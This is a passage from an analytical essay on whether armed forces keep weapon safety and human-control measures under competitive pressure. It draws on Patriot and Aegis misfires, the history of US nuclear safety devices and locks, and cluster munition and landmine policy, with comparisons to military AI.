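Scharre counts 2 fratricides in 11 engagements, or 18%. Ding counts 3 friendly-fire incidents in 12, or 25%, including the F-16's attack on the battery. The rate was tiny relative to the opportunities for error, since the Army had deployed 60 batteries, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Ding reports that pilots still feared flying through airspace that Patriots covered because the radars locked on to them so often.

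A human in the loop did not prevent the Tornado's loss, and an internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". But human control allowed the Army to stop after each mistake, and Scharre argues that a Patriot that nobody could halt could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. Nobody can test that claim, but the lock-on to the F-16 so soon after the Tornado's loss makes it plausible.

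After the war, the military upgraded the Patriot's software and changed its displays and controls. Operators began to train on similar scenarios so that they would not defer to the computer. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over firing. In C-RAM, a later US system that defends bases against rockets and mortars, the software marks a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, and a person must still approve each target.

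These changes support the control argument. The Army accepted slower reactions during a war to avoid killing friendly aircrew. However, the coalition was winning and could tolerate the delay.

### Wider wars and hijacked weapons

Leaders also worry that a mistaken shot could escalate into war. Governments often send forces to disputed borders with instructions that CNAS summarises as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A person can balance both parts of that order, but a simple program will follow its firing rule even when the rule no longer makes sense. Scharre argues that patrols by reusable drones are especially risky. Launching a single-use munition is already a decision to attack, but an armed autonomous drone can patrol before any fighting begins, so software may decide whether a war starts. Not every leader will want to avoid that risk, since states sometimes create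 danger deliberately to deter or coerce a rival.

An enemy can also try to use the weapon against its owner by breaking into its software or feeding it false data. An enemy who knows what makes the weapon fire can provoke it into firing at the wrong moment, so the predictability that a commander wants can also help her opponent. A soldier who heard a radio order to attack her own side would probably suspect a trick, but a program might be unable to. Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise expect rivals to target the data and judgement that military AI depends on, according to the abstract reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022).

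Scharre considers it strange to cut a weapon's radio link to keep hackers out, because malware could still get in during maintenance and the army would have given up its means of retaking control. Jamming, now common in Ukraine, is a better reason to do without the link, since the enemy may block it anyway.

### What must a misfire cost?

An army may still have to give up some performance to get control. Suppose it must choose between two weapons. System A waits for a person's approval, hits its target in 70% of launches and attacks something it should not in 1%. System B acts without approval, hits its target in 85% of launches and attacks something it should not in 8%.

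Suppose that one misfire does as much harm as L hits do good. Over 100 launches, A is worth 70 − L and B is worth 85 − 8L. The army should prefer B if

85 − 8L > 70 − L, which simplifies to L < 15/7, or about 2.1.

An army that considers a misfire three times as bad as a hit is good should therefore buy A, although B hits more often. If jamming cuts A's hit rate to 30% and changes nothing else, B is better as long as L is below 55/7, or about 7.9. An army with an L of 5 would then switch from A to B, even though it cared as much as before about its own troops.

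This comparison treats each misfire as a single wrong attack. If nobody can stop B quickly, one misfire might mean three wrong attacks, and L then has to be much lower before B is worth buying:

| Wrong attacks per misfire by B | B is better without jamming if L is below | B is better with A jammed if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

L depends on the circumstances. It is lower in an empty stretch of sea than above a busy friendly airfield. Scharre accepts that a weaker army, or a state whose survival is in danger, may reasonably take bigger operational risks, which amounts to a lower L.

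The army also has to know how often B misfires. If it believed the rate was 2% when it was really 8%, it would choose B for any L below 15, even without jamming. Mistakes this large are quite possible. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

### Wanting control and buying it

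A military may want control and still buy weapons that are hard to control. Ding blames the "waterfall" method by which the US military usually acquires software for this. Officials write the requirements, and contractors then design, build, test and deliver the system in a fixed order. The people who will operate the system have little say until near the end, when changing the design is difficult and expensive.

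Ding's explanation differs from two older ones. Normal accident theory holds that complex systems will eventually fail disastrously if one fault can set off the next before anyone can intervene. High-reliability theory holds that experienced crews and a strong safety culture can prevent such failures. Scharre describes the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents. Ding accepts that ghost tracks fit this description but argues that much of the rest was foreseeable, and he has the better case on the Tornado. The identification system had performed badly in training exercises. Testers had also found that the software might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or prepared operators for it.

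He finds a similar failure behind the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had urged the company to display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without that figure, operators had to compare readings and do the arithmetic themselves during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy would respond to a requirements document with a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown mentions the ship's captain over 70 times but never mentions RCA.

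Ding contrasts these cases with Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that works with users to develop its programs in short cycles. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, its flight-planning tool struggled with the number of flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours with advice from the people using it. The comparison is weak, as Ding partly acknowledges, because it covers a single mission in which a software error was less dangerous than a mistaken missile launch. All his cases are American. He chose three of them because an accident had occurred, so they show how late feedback can lead to accidents but not how often it does.

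Still, Ding's account is a problem for the control argument, which relies on buyers to demand control. Nobody in these programmes wanted operators to misunderstand their equipment, and Ding does not trace the flaws to pressure from a foreign rival. Contractors were protecting profitable contracts, and procurement officials were used to the old method. The Pentagon has recently promoted earlier contact with users, mainly for efficiency. If it follows through, it may get software that is quicker to deliver and easier to control, with little or no safety tax. Ding doubts it will, because so far it has done much less of this than it has called for.

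### Would a commander trust a machine as she trusts a lieutenant?

Armies do not always want close control. Under mission command, a commander sets the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They can then keep fighting when the plan fails or they lose contact with headquarters. A commander who gives a lieutenant that freedom might also give it to a machine that shoots more accurately.

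But a commander wants more from a lieutenant than obedience. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's instructions were to report an attack to his superiors. He thought it absurd that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Good subordinates sometimes depart from their orders in ways their commanders would have approved.

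A commander trusts a lieutenant partly because they have had similar training, and because the lieutenant will answer for his mistakes and may die from them. The commander has none of these reasons to trust a weapon's software.

Language models now routinely interpret loosely worded instructions, so CNAS's 2021 claim that even the most advanced AI had no ability to understand broad guidance is no longer true. But following an instruction in familiar conditions is little evidence that a system would set it aside when it should. Scharre told Rodriguez that nobody really knows what training data for a surprise attack would look like, so it would be hard to find out in advance whether an AI system would do what Petrov did.

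For narrow tasks, a commander might reasonably trust a machine more than a person, because engineers can test it thousands of times and it does not tire. At least 30 countries already have defences that can fire automatically when missiles or rockets arrive too quickly for people to respond. These systems target objects rather than people, and they protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases, where the crew can physically disable them. If an army used the same automatic modes on distant drones, its operators would have to stop them through software, and a hacker who made a drone fire at the wrong target might also be able to block the command to stop.

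## What does the history of nuclear weapon safety devices show?

Nuclear weapons are a long-running test of whether armed forces will accept controls on a weapon they may need within minutes. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, says the weapons must always work if the president authorises their use and never work if he does not. These requirements conflict, in what is called the always/never problem, because a device that keeps a weapon from firing by mistake may also break and keep it from firing when ordered.

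At first the United States could largely avoid the problem. Crews kept the nuclear material of early bombs in a separate capsule and planned to insert it on the way to the target. When a bomber carrying one of these bombs crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (1998). But as fear of a surprise attack grew, last-minute assembly came to seem too slow, and from 1957 the armed forces received "sealed-pit" weapons with the nuclear material permanently inside. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, had already begun to keep some of them fuelled and loaded around the clock. It did not tell the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of weapon design, which found out only when the capsules in older bombs overheated.

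Rivalry had therefore removed the best available safety measure, as the racing argument predicts. Engineers spent the next four decades trying to restore safety without giving up the speed.

### How the devices work

In an implosion weapon, high explosive surrounds a nuclear core and has to detonate at many points at once to compress it evenly. A crash or a fire may set the explosive off at a single point. The newsletter writer Crawford (2023) explains that in a one-point safe weapon, this lopsided detonation tears the weapon apart instead of compressing the core. Under the US standard, any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT counts as a failure.

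A one-point-safe weapon can still scatter plutonium if its high explosive detonates. Insensitive high explosive makes such a detonation much less likely. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a report for the House Armed Services Committee, gives the impact speed that can cause detonation as about 100 miles per hour for conventional high explosive and 1,200 to 1,300 for the insensitive kind. But insensitive high explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

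An environmental sensing device is a switch that keeps a warhead's arming circuit disconnected until it detects the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that is dropped or connected to the wrong equipment isn't exposed to those conditions, so it stays unarmed.

Strong links and weak links protect a weapon in accidents too chaotic to predict. Engineers put the parts that trigger the explosion behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Electricity can get in only through a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that lets it through after receiving a particular pattern, often of 24 pulses. With two possible pulses at each step, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, patterns. Most strong links also lock after one wrong pulse, so further electrical noise cannot open them.

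Drell and colleagues credited a single strong link with a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Two in a row give

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

but only if whatever defeats one does not also defeat the other. Designers therefore use two different mechanisms. One responds to a signal that a person sends, the other to the weapon's flight path. Even these would fail in a hot enough fire, so the weapon also has a weak link, such as a capacitor that it needs in order to detonate and that melts at a fairly low temperature. The capacitor should be ruined before the strong links give way.

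All these devices guard against accidents, whereas a permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps troops from arming a weapon without authorisation. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) writes that PALs are meant to stop enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies, and that they were originally introduced because of allies. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains why his laboratory kept safety devices and locks separate. A safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally when the weapon is already on its way to the target, but a PAL should open soon after the order arrives so that the troops can get ready.

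### Safety switches and goofproofers

The US Army objected to environmental sensing devices in the late 1950s. Sandia wanted to put them in the Jupiter missile's warhead, where they would close the arming circuit as the missile slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. An Army project officer replied that they might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment at the critical moment. Sandia's engineers, including Stevens, turned the devices around so that they sensed the launch instead. An Air Force safety group then endorsed them, but Stevens says the Army never accepted that they were necessary.

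Pride also contributed to resistance to the devices. Engineers nicknamed them "goofproofers", and somebody bluntly told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. Even project teams inside Sandia resented the order to install them. Still, from 1959 to 1961, only a few years after proposing the idea, Sandia ran a programme to retrofit warheads bound for Europe.

In another dispute, Sandia found that a crew could arm a bomb in flight with two simple switching operations. It designed a better control box, but the armed services declined to pay for it. SAC nevertheless began installing the box in 1958 and added a separate switch for a second crew member in 1959. In a June 1960 directive, the Pentagon promised "the maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so the degree of safety depended on who set those requirements.

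### Locks for the weapons in Europe

Concern about American weapons on allied bases led to the permissive action link (PAL). In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured nuclear sites in Europe. The weapons there legally belonged to the United States, but some were already on allied aircraft and missiles, guarded by a few Americans. The members came home worried that allied troops could easily take them.

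The technology for a solution already existed. In 1958 Fred Iklé of RAND had suggested a lock inside the warhead. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a coded switch for demolition charges. Soldiers carry these charges into place, so there is no launch for a sensor to detect. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who had seen a briefing on the switch and went on the European tour, connected the switch with the committee's concerns.

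President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for locks. According to an Archive history reprinted by OpEdNews, they considered custody and control already satisfactory and argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. A State Department official thought a lock could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, though it would remove the main motive for doing so. The services disliked the original name, "prescribed action link", and insisted on replacing "prescribed" with "permissive".

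Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do:

- stop a mentally disturbed individual;
- meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle;
- make a stolen weapon useless.

He thought that existing safeguards already went some way towards the first, and that the last would need more research. On 6 June, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy chose the broadest of five options. It covered every US nuclear weapon in the European theatre, including those American forces held. The estimated cost was $23.4 million, with completion in August 1964. The following March, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme priority over almost everything else.

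The locks were due to go from invention to installation in about four years. They were cheap, and they solved an urgent problem with allies that had little to do with how fast the Soviets were developing weapons. They also let Kennedy resume deployments, which fits Stafford and colleagues' finding that better safety can lead a state to deploy more of a dangerous technology.

Officers had some reason to complain, because early PAL equipment ran on batteries that became unreliable, and a dead battery could leave troops unable to unlock a weapon. Stevens reports that some officers remained resentful for decades.

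### Who holds the code?

Who controls a locked nuclear weapon depends on who has the combination to the lock. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the combination. If necessary, Washington could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore readiness to what it was before the lock was added.

The political scientist Peter Feaver described this choice in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Under assertive control, political leaders keep the means of using nuclear weapons to themselves. This favours "never", but the country may be unable to retaliate if its leaders are killed. Delegative control favours "always" by giving military officers the weapons and the authority to use them, at the risk that somebody fires without permission. Eisenhower's secret instructions to his commanders in Europe were delegative. Kennedy's locks made assertive control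 possible, but a president could still delegate by handing out the codes.

Officials were slow to decide on locks for the Minuteman missile. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put the decision off until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command later installed the locks but set every code to eight zeros, and left them that way until 1977. He recalled that crews had to check, as an item on their checklist, that the dials showed only zeros. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair's account is first-hand and the Air Force's denial is official, but neither has published documents from the period that would settle the matter.

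The history of the rest of the strategic force is less disputed. Strategic Air Command (SAC) resisted locks on its bombs for almost twenty years. Until the 1990s, American submarine crews could launch their missiles without a code from outside the boat, because a crew that had lost contact with Washington might be the last one able to retaliate. The weapons whose readiness the armed forces valued most were therefore the slowest to get locks.

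### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute and the other broke apart on the ground. By later accounts, only one switch in one of them, still set to "off", prevented a full nuclear explosion. Engineers knew of about thirty other incidents in which the same type of switch had moved by accident.

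When the B-52 crashed, earlier safety reviews had already led to a planned modification that would have made the bombs respond better. The crash led the Air Force to withdraw that type of bomb from deployment until crews had modified it, but it did not prompt the invention itself. Stevens adds that, to his knowledge, nobody in the nuclear safety community had a procedure for checking that units installed such modifications on time.

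Five years later, on 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. The explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs detonated on impact and spread plutonium over the area. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. The fire destroyed its four bombs and again caused widespread contamination. SAC then stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. This reduced readiness, but by 1968 the United States also had more than 1,000 long-range missiles, so the loss was much smaller than it would have been in 1960.

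Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each accident had the same chance p of causing an explosion, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³², which is above 5% as long as p is below about 9%. So the record alone can't rule out a chance of nearly 9% per accident, though in reality some accidents were far more dangerous than others.

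The political scientist Scott Sagan also studied near misses. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he tested normal accident theory and high-reliability theory against the history of US nuclear forces. He found many more close calls than the forces' reputation suggested, and concluded that normal accident theory explained them better. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors.

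Sagan found that safeguards could create danger. The B-52 that crashed at Thule was there partly to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that Strategic Air Command (SAC) could distinguish a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. If one of its bombs had exploded and destroyed the base, SAC would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as it would have in an attack.

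### Eighteen years to reach half the arsenal

Before the Thule accident, designers often promised that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was one in a million, without saying whether they meant per weapon, per year or for the entire arsenal. If they meant per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 would carry a risk of about one in 100. In 1968 the Pentagon set clearer limits of one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in any single accident.

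Sandia then found that it could not show that existing weapons met the accident limit. Engineers had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood describe this approach as expecting the accident to "manufacture" a safety device. When Sandia's testers burned real components, they found that melted solder could flow back and reconnect wires, and that charred circuit boards could conduct electricity.

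Sandia had the full system of strong and weak links by 1972, although Sandia Lab News (2013) dates the first strong links to the 1960s. The B61-5 bomb became the first weapon to use the system in 1977, according to Sandia National Laboratories. But the ageing F-4 fighters that carried the bomb in Europe could not send the required signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it when they entered the PAL code, but the Air Force bypassed one of the two strong links when it loaded the bomb, and kept aircraft on alert with the link bypassed.

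Older weapons were the bigger problem. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president at Sandia, wrote to Washington recommending that the government modify or retire several of them. Defence officials ordered studies. They worried that the changes would be expensive and take money from new weapons. Some of Fowler's own colleagues feared that a retrofit would amount to admitting a mistake. Over the next fifteen years, Sandia engineers showed their burned circuit boards to thousands of people. Work to improve one widely used bomb began in 1984 but stopped a year later, when the money ran out.

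The SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried on runway alert, finally forced a decision. Fowler's letter had covered its warhead. In 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The missile stayed on alert until June 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed it after the press and Congress had taken up the issue.

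That December, Drell and colleagues reported that about 52% of the arsenal had the new electrical safety system, eighteen years after its invention. They called the system relatively simple and inexpensive, and found no technical reason to delay the electrical improvements any longer. Only 25% of the arsenal had insensitive explosive, which had entered service in 1979. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest remaining weapons still had no strong links that needed a special signal, and little or no space to fit them. Sandia Lab News reported in 2013 that a factory had just built the 1,000th strong link for a refurbished submarine warhead.

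Competition with the Soviet Union might explain why the armed forces put new weapons ahead of making old ones safer, but it can't explain all of this delay. Much of the resistance came from pride, divided responsibility and a reluctance to pay. Ding found similar causes behind the faults in the Patriot and Aegis systems.

### What the Navy would have given up

The Navy's W88 warhead is the clearest case of a safety tax, because the price is public. In 1983 the Navy chose conventional explosive for it. With insensitive explosive, a Trident II submarine missile would have needed one of three compromises:

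- eight warheads at full range, each with a modestly lower yield;
- eight full-strength warheads, with perhaps 10% less range;
- seven warheads instead of eight, with the same range and yield.

The Navy gave high priority to maximum range with a full load. It also thought the safety benefit was minor, since it handled its missiles far from large populations. Drell and colleagues were less sure, because the warheads sat around a rocket motor that could detonate. A safer propellant would have shortened the missile's range by less than 4%. When news reports raised the issue in May 1990, Cheney said that the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed", according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

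How much range the missile lost to safety features also depended on arms control. Drell and colleagues noted that if a treaty reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a version with all the safety features could fly even farther than the existing one. Range was a problem because the Navy wanted to load the missile fully, which it wanted to do because of the rivalry.

The table summarises how each device spread in the United States.

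| Device | Who pushed for it | Who resisted, and why | From invention to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | Weapon laboratories | Little known resistance | Common in the 1950s, with a uniform standard from 1968 |
| Environmental sensing devices | Sandia | Army, which feared interference with arming | About three years for warheads in Europe |
| PALs | Congress, Kennedy's advisers, weapon laboratories | Joint Chiefs and SAC, which feared delay | About four years in Europe, twenty or more for strategic weapons |
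| Strong and weak links | Sandia | Defence officials and some laboratory managers, over money and priorities | Eighteen years to reach half the arsenal |
| Insensitive explosive | Weapon laboratories, the Senate Armed Services Committee | Navy, over range; too bulky for Army shells | A quarter of the arsenal after eleven years |

Sandia had a stake in safety work. Mello (1995) argued in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a brief for a California campaign group, that the remaining arsenal was already protected against accidental nuclear explosions, and that an endless search for safety guaranteed large budgets. The armed services also had bad experiences with safety devices. A mechanical device from another laboratory, meant to ensure "never", caused a failure of "always" when it jammed in storage because its metal parts behaved differently without oxygen. This left the Navy with submarine warheads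 that might not have worked, and repairing them took a costly retrofit.

### Moscow, London and Islamabad

The Soviet Union leaned towards assertive control. The Communist Party distrusted independent commanders, and for years the KGB, the security service, guarded warheads separately from the troops who would fire them. But a system that depends on a few leaders is vulnerable to a strike that kills them. In the mid-1980s the Soviet military introduced Perimeter, a backup system for ordering retaliation. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If a small crew in a deep bunker then lost contact with the General Staff and sensors detected nuclear explosions, the crew could launch rockets that would broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles.

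Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter was automatic. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. Perimeter also gave leaders a reason to wait when a warning was uncertain, since they no longer had to fire for fear of losing the chance. Automation therefore helped a suspicious government avoid giving its officers more authority in peacetime. Automated systems could also produce misleading results. Scharre gave Rodriguez the example of VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet program that estimated the likelihood of an American surprise attack. KGB officers filled it with worthless data because they advanced by filing reports.

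Britain relied on trust. The Royal Air Force armed its last nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's until it retired them in 1998, according to a 2007 BBC report. British submarine crews don't need a code from London to launch. On accident safety, however, Britain had an advisory committee that the Americans lacked. Hansard's *Nuclear weapon safety* records a defence minister telling Parliament that Drell's panel had recommended that the United States set up a similar one. When a peer asked whether Britain's new Trident warheads shared the defects described in the Drell report, another minister neither confirmed nor denied it and cited the country's good record, according to Hansard (1991).

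Pakistan's military largely controls the country's nuclear arsenal. Pakistani officials say the weapons have coded locks, and outside analysts believe Pakistan stores warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, much as the United States once kept its capsules separate. Outsiders cannot verify either claim. Pakistan has also developed short-range missiles for use against an Indian invasion. These would be useful only if they reached the front quickly, which would pressure commanders to assemble them early and hand over the codes.

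All three countries faced serious rivals but adopted different arrangements, so rivalry alone does not determine how much control a state imposes. The degree of control also depends on how much leaders trust their officers.

### How much does this support the control argument?

Nuclear control devices spread during the Cold War, which counts against the claim that competition eliminates any safeguard that costs money. The US government paid for locks, retrofits and burned circuit boards while it believed that the Soviet Union might attack without warning. But the devices usually arrived late, often only after accidents or political embarrassment, and the pressure for them usually came from civilians and laboratory engineers.

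The history of permissive action links (PALs) fits poorly with the control argument, which expects commanders themselves to demand control. American officers wanted controllable weapons, but they believed they already had them because they trusted their own people and procedures. PALs transferred control from those officers to the president, and the officers experienced this as a loss. For nuclear weapons, the control argument works better if the "user" is a head of government than if it is an air force general.

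The racing argument best fits the history of devices that threatened readiness or performance, such as locks on strategic weapons and insensitive explosive on the W88. It fits less well with strong links, which were cheap and should have spread quickly under either argument. None of these devices has been tested in a nuclear war, which would be the hardest test.

The comparison with AI fails partly because a nuclear bomb makes no decisions after its release, so a lock on arming it provides most of the control anyone could want. An AI system may cause trouble even after an authorised person has switched it on. A permissive action link (PAL) on a drone would stop a thief from launching it, but would not prevent the drone from mistaking a school for a military target.

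Nuclear safety also depends on physical parts that fail in predictable ways. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, explains that passive features allow designers to claim risks of one in a million with limited testing and no nuclear explosions. A capacitor that melts at a known temperature will melt whatever the cause of the fire. Nobody can yet identify the part of a neural network that must fail first, and a software update may change how the whole system behaves. AI is also harder to test. Sandia could burn a strong link in a laboratory, but nobody can stage a real surprise attack to test an AI warning system.

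*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons largely unfounded, partly because AI is a way of automating tasks or supporting decisions rather than a weapon itself. But it also argues that having a rival is a poor excuse for abandoning formal methods of deciding how much risk is acceptable, since American engineers developed those methods during the nuclear arms race.

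The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how often they are used. Armed forces have prepared to use nuclear weapons for eight decades but have used them in only one war, so a lock that adds a minute inconveniences crews mainly in exercises. Soldiers may use AI every day, in which case they would notice every delay. They would also see more of its mistakes, though a bad recommendation is easier to overlook than an accident like the 1966 crash that dropped hydrogen bombs near the Spanish village of Palomares.

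## Have safety limits on mines, cluster munitions and counter-drone weapons survived pressure?

Nuclear locks and safety switches protect the state that owns the weapon as well as everyone else. Landmines and cluster munitions are a harder test, because the people they harm by accident are mostly civilians, often hurt long after the soldiers who used the weapons have left. A commander's wish to control her weapons gives her little reason to prevent that harm.

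### How the weapons outlast their purpose

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill whoever disturbs them years later. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and that 87% of the victims whose status was known were civilians. Mines Action Canada (2026) attributes 946 of these casualties to attacks and 117 to leftover submunitions, so more reliable submunitions would have prevented only a small part of that year's harm. But leftover submunitions still kill farmers and children in Laos more than 50 years after American bombing ended.

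An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and an ordinary one remains dangerous until somebody clears it or sets it off. To limit this danger, engineers fit some mines with a self-destruct timer that blows the mine up after a set period. If the timer fails, self-deactivation makes the mine inert once a part it needs, such as a battery, runs down. *Mines in the Street*, from the aviation blog MiGFlug, gives timer settings of 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days for the Gator, an American mine system that aircraft drop.

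Pentagon officials claimed in 2020 that an American antipersonnel mine had a 6 in 1 million chance of staying active past its set period, according to The Washington Times (2020). Ordnance experts have long warned that such mines often fail to shut down, according to *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless the mines work much worse in the field than in tests.

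The timer also creates a danger, because a mine may explode hours or days later beside somebody who doesn't know it is there, as Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch explained in CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. In March 2026 images appeared to show Gator anti-tank mines in a village near Shiraz in Iran, and Iranian state television said they had killed several people. US Central Command declined to say whether it had used them.

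### The 1% limit on cluster munitions

In July 2008 US Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved a policy that called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility", according to a campaigners' statement in Common Dreams (2010). But the policy also barred US forces from using, after 2018, any cluster weapon in which more than 1% of the submunitions failed to explode. The armed forces had ten years to replace their existing stocks.

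The Pentagon abandoned the limit in November 2017, before the deadline arrived. It still considered cluster munitions a military necessity, and it wanted commanders to be able to use the less reliable ones in extreme situations to meet immediate wartime demands. It set no new deadline for replacing them. Yet the United States was hardly using these weapons. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* records only one American use after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an attack in Yemen in 2009. The Pentagon therefore gave up the limit because of a war it might have to fight, as selection by anticipation would lead us to expect.

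In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine cluster shells from its old stock, potentially hundreds of thousands of them. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances*, the administration's reason was that American factories were not making enough artillery rounds each month to meet Ukraine's needs. US law prohibits exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%, but a president can bypass the ban by declaring the aid "vital to the security interests of the United States". Biden did this for at least seven transfers by October 2024 without disclosing the quantities, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

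American officials said that fewer than 3% of the submunitions would fail. Defense News (2023) set this beside a Red Cross figure of up to 40% for some cluster munitions. The difference matters a great deal on the ground:

| Failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Unexploded per 100,000 submunitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The limit in the 2008 policy | 1,000 |
| 3% | Upper end of the US claim for Ukraine's supply | 3,000 |
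| 40% | Red Cross, for the worst cases | 40,000 |

The Red Cross figure also covers other weapons, so it does not disprove the American one. But the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the shells came from old stockpiles and had older fuses with few safety features, and that even the most generous estimates of the shells' failure rate exceeded 1%.

Ukraine was fighting off an invasion and short of ammunition, so it had understandably asked for the cluster shells repeatedly, although its own citizens would have to live among the duds. The decision was even easier for Washington, because neither the invasion nor the duds threatened Americans at home.

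In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Turkey send Ukraine American cluster munitions that had been in Turkish depots since the 1980s (Aris, 2026, *Russia demands answers from US, Turkey over cluster bombs for Ukraine*). The Pentagon is also buying new cluster shells from an Israeli state-owned company for at least $210 million (Human Rights Watch, 2026, *US*). New submunitions may fail to explode less often than old ones, so the purchase does not necessarily reduce safety.

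### What changed in American mine policy, and what stayed

The United States never joined the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, arguing that it needed them in Korea. Since 2014, each new president has changed where American forces may use them. President Obama's 2014 policy confined them to the Korean peninsula. In January 2020 the first Trump administration removed that restriction. In a statement reprinted by Defense-Aerospace, the Pentagon cited an era of "strategic competition" and said that the United States would "not sacrifice American servicemembers' safety". President Biden restored the restriction in June 2022. But in late 2024 he agreed to give Ukraine antipersonnel mines, and approved a second batch twelve days after the first, according to the Stimson Center.

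On 2 December 2025 Hegseth cancelled Biden's policy in a memo from the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He argued that mines slow an attacker and steer it towards places where American firepower can destroy it, and that this takes fewer troops and munitions. The memo removed all geographic limits and let the senior commander in each region authorise mines in major operations or other exceptional circumstances. It also ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days. Interim rules would apply until Hegseth signed the new policy. The following April, Human Rights Watch was still asking him what the current policy was, in *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026).

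The interim rules still keep the most important technical safeguard. American forces may not use "persistent" mines, which lack self-destruct and self-deactivation devices. Every mine they activate must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it. According to the memo, this protects civilians better in some respects than international law requires, since the relevant protocol demands these devices only on antipersonnel mines delivered from a distance, such as by aircraft or artillery. The 2020 policy had the same 30-day rule, so the safeguard survived two administrations' efforts to make mines easier to use.

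Hegseth also encouraged the services to buy, where feasible and affordable, systems that troops can activate remotely when an attack is likely and switch off afterwards. Commanders would have their own reason to want this control, because their troops could cross the minefield, and it would also reduce the danger to civilians between attacks.

### Russia's neighbours leave the mine ban

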